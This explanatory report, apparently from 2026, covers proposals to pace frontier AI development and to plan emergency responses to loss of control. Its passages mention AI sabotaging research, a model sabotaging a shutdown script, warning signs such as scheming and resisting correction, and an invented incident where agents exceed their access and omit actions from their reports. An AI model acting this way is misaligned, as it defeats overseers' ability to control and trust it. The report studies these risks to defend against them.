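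People could check every result, but that would limit the speedup. If checking a result takes a fifth as long as producing it used to take, research can go at most five times as fast with the same staff, even if the AI does its part instantly. Repeating experiments, as the essay suggests, catches chance errors but may not catch sabotage, since copies of one model could share the same hidden aim. A company could reduce this risk by checking results with another developer's model or with an older model it has more reason to trust.

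The AI Futures Project does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even allowing for companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei's essay is more hopeful. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic calls its August results "early positive signals" that automated alignment training could become practical in the near term.

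The August results do not settle this disagreement, because they concern known failures in models that people can still test. The AI Futures Project is worried about systems more capable than the people judging them. In a more relevant experiment, people would hide an unwanted goal in a model and test whether automated researchers could find and remove it without being told what it was. Chan and colleagues mention exercises in which one team plants such a goal and another looks for it. Success would justify more trust in the automated researchers, although a goal that a model acquired by itself might be harder to find than a planted one.

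## Would slowing AI development buy enough time?

Companies that cannot build safeguards any faster can still try to make dangerous capabilities arrive later. In the earlier invented example, a safeguard that takes 24 months has a 40% chance of being ready before a danger whose median arrival date is 18 months away. Delaying the danger by a year, whenever it would otherwise have arrived, raises that chance to 63%, while a two-month delay raises it only to 43%. Most of what companies did or proposed in 2026 would probably delay dangerous capabilities by a few months at most.

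### The turn to pacing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the AI Futures Project). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to press headlines collected in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

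People can ask for tools without committing to a particular speed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a signer, as saying that most signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". They expect AI research to accelerate so much that even a restrained pace would exceed the current one.

Amodei said in September that he believed an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Models can now deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those failures directly.

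His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic did on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The November essay outlines a US law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block either step if the danger was unacceptable. The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could make much longer. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

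Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

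One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick after so public a statement. Outsiders cannot settle the question, though METR's embedded team might be able to.

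On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before going beyond those limits. Unlike a waiting period, which slows every company, the limits would stop only a company whose safeguards were not ready. They resemble if-then commitments that several companies make together.

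Such limits need a way to measure a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

### Four ways to slow a company down

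The AI Futures Project published four more detailed options about a week after the open letter. It suggested starting with the easiest to enforce and working towards those that would be better but harder to run, using only one of the two in the middle.

The easiest option is a pause. The government would require companies to use their computing power only to serve customers or leave it idle, so an inspector would only have to confirm that no chips were training or improving models. The project thinks the US government could impose this with almost no preparation. During the pause, companies could still generate training data to use once it ended, and people could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

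The next option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. An inspector would have to check that the customers were real, because a company could pay another firm to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations.

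Checking the safety share is harder, since much research makes models both safer and more capable. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for improvements that its competitors got for free. But companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant. The project would start with a share of about 5%, adjust the rules until they worked and then raise the share.

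A government could instead restrict which models do AI research, allowing companies to use only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. To enforce this, an inspector would have to look at what AI agents were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The lag would postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. People who doubt that AI greatly speeds up research would also have less reason to oppose the rule, because it would slow progress less if they are right.

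The last option limits risk directly. Embedded evaluators would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require companies to keep that chance below 1% a month. The project admits that this limit is enormously high, since US aviation rules allow about a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

A monthly limit also does not fix the total. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk is

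1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

If the same monthly risk limit slows development so that the dangerous period lasts 30 months, it allows a combined risk of about 60%. To keep the combined risk from rising, the regulator would have to lower the monthly limit as the period grew longer.

Most of these options depend on knowing what companies do with their computers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into those that help make models more capable and those that don't. Each company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In the fuller version, which has the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

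Counting all research computing matters because a limit on the size of each training run might leave most AI progress unaffected. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that better algorithms have contributed more to progress in recent years than larger training runs. Finding those algorithms still takes a lot of computing power for experiments.

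### The case against waiting for safety cases

In August the AI Futures Project considered the risk limit the ideal option if a government could run it well. The limit would reward a company for lowering risk by any means, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer but less efficient design. It would also slow development most near the end, when models are most dangerous and can help most with safety research. The risk assessments would rest on safety cases.

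By the end of November the project had come out against safety-case-based pacing for the time being. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to say yes, so dangerous work might continue with official approval.

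Westover also objects that judging each model before use overlooks theft, since a thief could use research ideas from a company that never released anything dangerous. A company that plans to stop only when danger is near may also find that its methods for stopping work less well than it expected. Slowing down now would do more to convince rivals than promising to stop later.

The August proposal already acknowledged some of these weaknesses, including the pressure on assessors, so Westover has mostly changed his mind about what should come first. He still wants a science of risk assessment, but until it exists he would rather have simple rules that take effect immediately, such as banning models less than six months old from AI research or sharply cutting the computing power for it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favour limits on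 computing power because these slow research at once, but would ideally combine them with a deployment lag.

The IFP takes nearly the opposite view on timing. It wants officials to specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and to shift resources away from them only after a company crosses a threshold. Waiting preserves the benefits of faster progress if the danger never materialises. But someone must then notice that the threshold has been crossed and decide what to do in time, a problem that Westover's rules mostly avoid.

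### How much delay each measure would buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. Larsen and Dean made a rougher estimate for a 15% limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one model's pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
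| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% limit on computing power from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI | About a year |

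The figures for the waiting periods are medians of wide distributions. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer period began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Amodei proposed that period only for models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These figures fit Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both sets come from the same underlying model.

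The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff and AI agents can still look for better algorithms, run experiments and improve existing models. They lose only six weeks of help from a somewhat better model. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster, a number invented for illustration. The work researchers do during the 42-day delay would have taken them 39.6 days (42/1.06) with the new model, so they fall behind by 2.4 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, they would fall behind by 21 days. The same delay would therefore have a much larger effect in a few years, or sooner if automation moves quickly.

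A waiting period delays AI development by more than its length might suggest because it applies to every generation of models. Research slows during each wait, so the next model arrives later and then has to wait as well. But the slowdown is small because the company keeps working with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not delay development by the year or two that he says could greatly reduce the risk.

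Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and the estimate measures only one kind of benefit. The new model's weights will exist at least six weeks later than planned, so Anthropic gets those six weeks to improve its security before there is anything new to steal. The extra time helps finish work that is nearly done. For a safeguard with a 24-month lead time, a three-day delay in the invented example adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of being ready before the dangerous capability arrives.

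Even the strictest measure in the table would gain only a year, which is shorter than some lead times. California passed SB 53 and brought it into force in a year, but creating the option of SL5 security takes two to four years. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something longer-lasting.

### What safety research would have to achieve

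A delay has little value unless somebody uses the time. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) lists three requirements for safe development: progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to restrain AI development. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has calculated how much progress safety research would have to make during a delay.

Gan distinguishes the risk of using a dangerous model, which recurs every month, from the risk of building a stronger one, which does not depend on how long building it takes. Slowing down leaves the risk of building unchanged but adds months in which people use dangerous models, so it makes a catastrophe more likely unless safety research reduces the danger in the meantime.

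The calculation covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work. This period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. A regulator promises to cap the danger in any month and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the leader.

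The danger at any moment is a hazard rate. If it stays constant at *h* a month, the chance of a catastrophe within a month is 1 − e^(−*h*). Using the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94% chance. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, or a 4.8% chance, so the unprotected hazard is about 57 times the ceiling.

To close that gap, safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times (log₂ 57). If a company uses all its computing power for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months (from the unrounded figures). The regulator can allow 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay.

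Safety research may turn out to be less productive than Gan assumed. If it is *a* times as productive, the work takes 17.2/*a* months. It fits within the deadline only if

17.2/*a* ≤ 30, so *a* ≥ 0.57.

At half the assumed productivity, for example, the work would take more than 34 months, and no rule would allow both promises to be kept. But 0.57 is too optimistic as a working target. It is enough only if every chip is used for safety work for the whole 30 months, which would leave none for building the more capable models.

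Gan's practical plan, "learn-then-replay", gets fairly close to that limit. For 12 months the company stops making its models more capable and puts all its computing power into safety research. It keeps buying chips, and Gan assumes that its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. The original development path, which used to take half of its computing power, now takes only an eighth. The company then follows that path exactly a year late and spends the other seven-eighths on safety.

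Under this plan, the company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get no service until the 30 months are over, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the research is as productive as assumed, the company can keep the same promises with 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose only 4.1%.

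An 8% chance of losing control would be much better than 75%, but it would still be 32 times the 0.25% limit Greenblatt used for a high-assurance safety case.

The timing of the pause matters as well as its length. In Gan's scenario, a pause in the last three months comes too late, even though three quarters of the danger arises then. By that stage the current model is already dangerous to use, and little of the danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause after month 15.9 makes things worse. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the risk to 15%.

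This conclusion depends on early lessons remaining useful for later models. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that they may not. Gan finds that if safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what people learned early no longer applies at the end, the best time to start a pause is month 9.2. The risk is then 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% from pausing immediately. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers adjustable limits on research computing to a pause, because a pause does not give people the most time at the critical levels of capability.

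### Which numbers are guesses

Nearly all the important numbers in the calculation are judgements. The 18 months, the 75% risk, the three companies and the 12-month lead come from an example by the AI Futures Project. The project also guessed that good regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan interpreted this as the effect of a 12-month pause and worked backwards to calculate that a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later danger.

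The requirement is that research be "0.57 times as productive as assumed", but Gan derived the assumed productivity from somebody's guess. No one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The doubts about automated alignment research add to the uncertainty.

Gan chose other inputs for illustration, such as how fast computing power grows and the even split between the two sources of danger. The 75% is also high compared with other estimates. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%. A lower starting risk does not change the required productivity if the ceiling falls in proportion, but it makes a year's delay worth less.

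The calculation still shows how a pacing policy depends on the size of the gap, the speed of research and the length of the lead. The 8% is not a forecast, but the relation between these factors would hold with different numbers. If a rival could catch up in 6 months instead of 12, for instance, the whole period could last only 24 months, and the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.72.

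Some of the benefit does not require slowing down. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers a company that shifts computing power from its customers to safety research without changing its capability research. Dangerous capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the risk falls from 75% to 51%. A country afraid of losing its lead could do this first.

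### Would China catch up?

The 12-month deadline in Gan's scenario represents the time China would need to match the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A pause would slow Chinese companies by leaving them less to copy. They learn a great deal from American models by training on the models' answers, a technique called distillation, and they use algorithms that Americans discovered.

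Poor security strengthens the argument for slowing down. If China can steal the best American models, it will soon have the models that the United States races to build. According to the project, slowing down while quickly improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead when the most dangerous models arrive.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) of the research organisation Forethought argues that the number of months is the wrong measure. According to Parrack, the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how many researchers a country has, so the United States could give up some of its lead and expect to regain it.

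The advantage may be less usable than it looks. Parrack considers the possibilities that China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, that export controls fail during the slowdown, and that the United States loses its lead by accident. The first seems especially relevant to a pause by a single company, because no American company controls close to the full nine-to-one advantage.

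Amodei also thinks the United States has room for some delay. He writes in his November essay that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he wants to protect that lead with export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

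Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is enough. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks many years of slower development are necessary, which is far longer than any American lead would last, so it would probably require an agreement with China. A slowdown in one country can buy about a year. An international agreement might buy decades, but it would take longer to negotiate and would need much stronger inspections, because a government can hide computers more easily than a company can.

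### Should development stop altogether?

Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a full pause. He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei mostly asserts that AI can be built safely, rather than arguing for it. Careful work does solve most of the safety problems of today's systems, but that is weak evidence about systems much more capable than their developers.

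The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. Its members were less united in August, when some favoured an immediate, aggressive slowdown and others thought this would make little difference or do slightly more good than harm. The project now argues that a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, which would help negotiate an agreement. If China kept racing, the project would have the United States resume at the slowest speed that kept it ahead, while trying to slow China down.

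Much of this disagreement is about whether a pause would change what others do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the case for carrying on. If a careful company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well with itself in the lead but only 60% with a rival ahead, stopping alone looks like a mistake.

But suppose that stopping might also persuade everyone else to slow down, and that things would then have a 90% chance of going well. If the chance of persuading them is *p*, stopping is the better choice when

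0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) > 0.8,

which means that *p* must be more than two-thirds. Few people would be that confident about one company's influence on its competitors. A government has better odds, because it can order its own companies to stop. It also risks less, since a country with a year's lead can try a pause for several months and still resume before a rival overtakes it. The same reasoning can therefore support both Amodei's refusal to stop Anthropic alone and the project's request for a national pause.

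Other critics fear that a pause would never end. The LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that investment explains most of AI's apparently exponential progress, and that a pause would scare investors away and make development hard to restart. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and so sees even a temporary pause as too dangerous.

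If AI progress depends mainly on money, it is less likely to speed itself up, which weakens one of the reasons for slowing development. But METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the money explanation, at least in that case. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the urgency for a different reason, because they expect AI to change society over decades.

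KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry that a pause might never end to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. Her argument is more convincing for a pause of a year than for one of several decades, in which companies might close and researchers retire. The effect on investors would also depend on how the pause was designed. Under the AI Futures Project's version, companies could keep selling their existing models and might even have more computing power to serve customers.

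Research can also speed up sharply when a pause ends if companies have kept buying chips in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a company that returned to spending half of its computing power on capability research after a year would do that research twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for long international agreements, which could leave huge amounts of computing power available if they collapsed.

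Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt development and then resume from a worse position, but he is more open to adjusting its speed. He complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, perhaps after another incident, and to choose a flawed version if no better one is ready. The AI Futures Project wants companies and the government to try its options on a small scale now, starting with a requirement that companies devote 5 to 20% of their computing power to safety research.

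## How would an emergency plan switch safeguards on quickly?

A few extra months to prepare help little if a company still needs weeks to agree on what to do when a model starts causing harm. Companies and governments can decide much of their response in advance, as nuclear power stations and stock exchanges do. An emergency mode is a set of safeguards and powers that people prepare beforehand and switch on when a stated trigger occurs. It needs warning signs, a trigger, someone with authority to act, prepared actions, communication and conditions for standing down.

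The timing condition still applies in an emergency, but the delays can total only hours. The goal for SL5 security is activation within six months, which is too slow to stop an incident that has already begun.

Most published plans deal with loss of control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) also covers a foreign actor stealing a powerful model and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Each case would need different actions, but the same duty officers, phone lines and legal powers could serve all three.

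### Warning signs

Intelligence agencies list the signs that would come before an attack and watch for them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, applied this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which lists seven signs: scheming, deceiving people, manipulating them, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, and drifting from intended behaviour over time.

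They grade the evidence from level 0, where nobody has seen any of the signs, to level 5, where controls have failed and people are being harmed on a large scale. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 laboratory trials, which by itself would count only towards level 1. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 includes consistent patterns or two signs in the same system. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that a system is hiding what it does.

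The scale separates research from commercial use, but some incidents fit both categories. In 2026, for example, AI agents broke into real outside companies during research tests. A developer that adopted the scale would have to decide where its internal agents fit.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that a system may already be widely used by level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it once they notice. An emergency plan should therefore start with small actions at lower levels.

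Overseers can miss a warning even when the evidence is in front of them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a language model to help generate about 250 ways control of an AI system could fail, then sorted them into about 30 groups. In one group, the overseers see what the system is doing, but their list of threats does not include that kind of harm. In another, the system has performed well for so long that the overseers have stopped checking its work. A longer list helps with the first problem, and for the second, a company could stage incidents to see whether anyone notices.

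Monitoring, complete logs and staff on duty at all hours to read them must be in place before an emergency. Outsiders also need ways to detect problems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. It recommends that governments track computing resources and protect whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues would add regular government interviews with company staff and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

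### The trigger

A trigger specifies when a worrying sign requires action. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, or even a shared definition of loss of control.

The definition of loss of control matters because some definitions would trigger an emergency constantly and others would trigger it too late. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill whose definition includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. The definition used by Bengio and colleagues requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and by then a company has missed its best chance to act.

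In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The threshold between the first two is the level of economic damage that US agencies use to define a national-level event. This should reduce false alarms, which make people sceptical of real emergencies. But damage is a poor trigger for an emergency plan, because it can be measured only after it has happened. Stix and colleagues leave open which deviations warn of something worse.

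Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, links the trigger to the action. The more harm an emergency measure would do, the more serious the incident must be to justify it. A simple way to apply this idea also takes account of uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *D* the damage that acting now would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when *pD* > *C*, or

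*p* > *C*/*D*.

Suppose that pausing an internal model for a day costs $5 million and might prevent $5 billion of damage. The company should pause it if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the danger is real. If shutting down a country's data centres costs $50 billion and might prevent $100 billion of damage, the government needs to be more than 50% sure. Waiting for better evidence may increase confidence that the danger is real, but it also reduces the damage that can be prevented, since some will already have happened.

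The formula works poorly for extinction risks, because *D* is so large that the slightest suspicion would justify almost anything. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level before anyone shuts off critical infrastructure such as power.

Some triggers can work without a person. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit breakers for accidents in which many AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Gruetzemacher prefers a series of increasingly strong measures against a system that is deliberately resisting control. People would authorise each measure and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

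Sarma and colleagues' doubts about trip wires concern how governments react to milestones in AI progress, but a breaker that pauses 40 agents for an hour needs no political agreement. With the breaker, nobody has to decide immediately whether the cause is an accident or a hostile system. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to make that decision.

### Who may act

A developer needs a duty officer with written authority to stop a model at any hour without calling a meeting. The officer needs deputies, and the developer must promise that nobody will lose their job over an honest false alarm. It makes sense to let one person stop a model but require two to restart it. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar two-person rule for restarting power systems after an emergency shutdown.

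Companies also have reasons not to stop. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a model makes a company's research ten times as fast, and tests suggest the model may soon be able to escape. The company uses the model anyway because it fears a less careful competitor will build something similar. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact.

Wasil and colleagues want an emergency unit within the US government that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. They also want the government to decide in advance which agency does what, since an AI emergency could involve cybersecurity, public health and the armed forces at once. Somani and colleagues give developers more responsibility, asking them to write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly.

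Both arrangements are necessary because a government unit will rarely know enough to act in the first hour, and a company cannot order its competitors to stop. But the unit can do little without legal powers, so someone should draft them before an emergency.

Rehearsals would also educate the people in charge. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises simulating AI crises and concluded that policymakers had little idea of what loss of control could involve.

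### Actions from mild to drastic

The costs and times below are rough judgements. The more drastic government measures follow Gruetzemacher's framework.

| Who acts | Action | Main cost | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Restrict access for some users or uses | Lost sales and complaints | Minutes |
| Company | Withdraw a model from all customers | Customers' products fail unless another model can replace it | Hours, though some customers may leave |
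| Company | Stop internal use | Research slows and staff lose their usual tools | Hours, plus time to check the model's earlier work |
| Company | Stop training | Idle chips and a later release | Hours, from the last saved version |
| Company | Isolate the weights | Even investigators can hardly use the model | Days, because every reconnection needs checks |
| Government | Order a company to take any of these steps | The same costs, and perhaps a lawsuit | Days |
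| Government | Shut down one data centre | Its other customers lose service | Days |
| Government | Shut down many data centres or parts of the internet | Shops, banks and suppliers stop working | Days or weeks, with lasting economic harm |
| Government | Shut off power or industrial production | People lose food, water and medical care | Power can return, but the dead cannot |

Gruetzemacher's mildest class of response covers everything up to shutting down a single data centre. The second class is wider restrictions on infrastructure. The third, shutting down power and production, could harm billions of people and is meant only for cases where humanity would otherwise lose control of its future.

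The company's emergency actions address different threats, so a stronger action cannot always replace a weaker one. Withdrawing a public model does not stop agents running inside the company, and stopping a training run does not affect models that have finished training. Isolating the weights protects against further theft but does not recover a stolen copy. The plan should therefore match actions to threats, so that a duty officer who learns that customers are using a model to design a pathogen does not start by halting a training run.

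Each action needs equipment that works in an emergency. A company needs an older model ready to take over so that it can withdraw a newer one without cutting off its customers. It also needs recent saved versions of a model in training so that it can stop without losing much progress. Companies that rent out computers need a way to identify and suspend the right accounts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies could vet outside experts in advance and call on them for help.

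Stix and colleagues advise giving each system only the permissions its task requires, which leaves less to do in an emergency. If an agent has never had permission to send emails or rent computers, nobody has to revoke that permission. They expect commercial pressure to erode such limits over time, which is partly why they also call for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

### Whom to tell, and when

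In an emergency, a company needs to reach its own staff, the firms that supply its computers, the government and probably its competitors, whose models may have the same fault. It needs a phone list and a way to communicate that does not depend on the affected systems. Wasil and colleagues propose a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

Existing reporting deadlines are too long for an emergency. According to Zhang and colleagues, California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit for safety incidents will be 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

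These limits suit a report that explains what happened, but an emergency warning has to go out within an hour or so, when the company knows little and may be wrong. Companies will be slow to send such warnings if lawyers have to approve every word. The EU code helps by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a standard form that accepts "unknown" as an answer would help too.

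### When to stand down

Ending an incident takes more than stopping the model. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which halts the damage, from neutralisation, which removes its cause. If a company reconnects everything after containment alone, the cause is still there and the damage can resume.

The plan should state the conditions for restarting in advance, because during an emergency staff will be tired and the company will be losing money. For example, it could require investigators to find the cause, account for every known copy of the model and test the repair. Gruetzemacher suggests first restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. An evaluator from outside the company could then approve the full restart, since managers will be under pressure to declare the problem solved.

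Zhang and colleagues recommend following an incident with an investigation that looks for failures without punishing anyone, because the people closest to the incident will then speak more honestly. The company would update its plan and use the incident in its next rehearsal.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

An imaginary company, Alder, uses 3,000 copies of an unreleased model as research agents and sells an older model to the public. At 01:00 on a Saturday, its monitoring system detects 40 agents using computer accounts unrelated to their tasks, and a circuit breaker pauses them. The duty officer compares the agents' reports with the logs and finds that several left out what they had done. Two warning signs in one case trigger Alder's emergency plan, so at 01:30 she stops all internal use of the model.

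By 02:00 she has sent a four-line message to Alder's head of security, the government's duty officer and the firm that Alder rents its computers from. In it she tells them what she knows, what she doesn't know and when she will write again.

At 03:00 the security team finds that the agents have also reached a supplier's computers. The supplier disconnects the affected machines and the rental firm suspends the accounts. At 05:00 the team discovers that its log-summarising program runs on the model it has just switched off. The team changes to another developer's model and has people read the most important logs, which is much slower.

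At 08:00 Alder isolates the current model's weights. It also stops training its next model, because the agents wrote some of the training code. The public product stays up, since it uses the older model and shows none of the signs. At 10:00 the government's emergency unit considers closing the whole data centre but decides not to, because a hospital group uses the same building and Alder's agents are no longer running. The unit asks other developers to look for the same behaviour, and one pauses its own agents.

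At noon, investigators still cannot account for one backup at a data centre abroad. They take nine hours to find out who there can authorise a search, and the backup turns out to contain no model weights.

On Tuesday Alder traces the problem to a badly written instruction and permissions that were far too broad. It restarts 50 agents without network access and watches them for two days. It restarts the rest the following Monday, after an outside evaluator agrees.

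The full stop came half an hour after the first sign. If the alert had sat in an inbox until 09:00 on Monday, the agents would have had 56 hours before anyone responded. Stopping them was fairly cheap. If Alder has 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving them all idle costs $200,000 an hour. If the duty officer had found an innocent explanation by 08:30, the false alarm would have cost about $1.4 million. The longest avoidable delay was the search for a contact abroad, which nobody had prepared for.

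### How such a plan could fail

False alarms will greatly outnumber real ones, because real emergencies are rare. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days and catches 90% of real emergencies, which occur once every five years, the company will get about 18 false alarms and 0.9 real ones on average over five years. Fewer than one alarm in 20 is then real. If a reviewer dismisses 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones, nearly half of the confirmed alarms are real, but the monitor and the reviewer together now miss 19% of real emergencies. A company can tolerate these error rates if an unconfirmed alarm causes only a short pause and more disruptive measures require a confirmed one.

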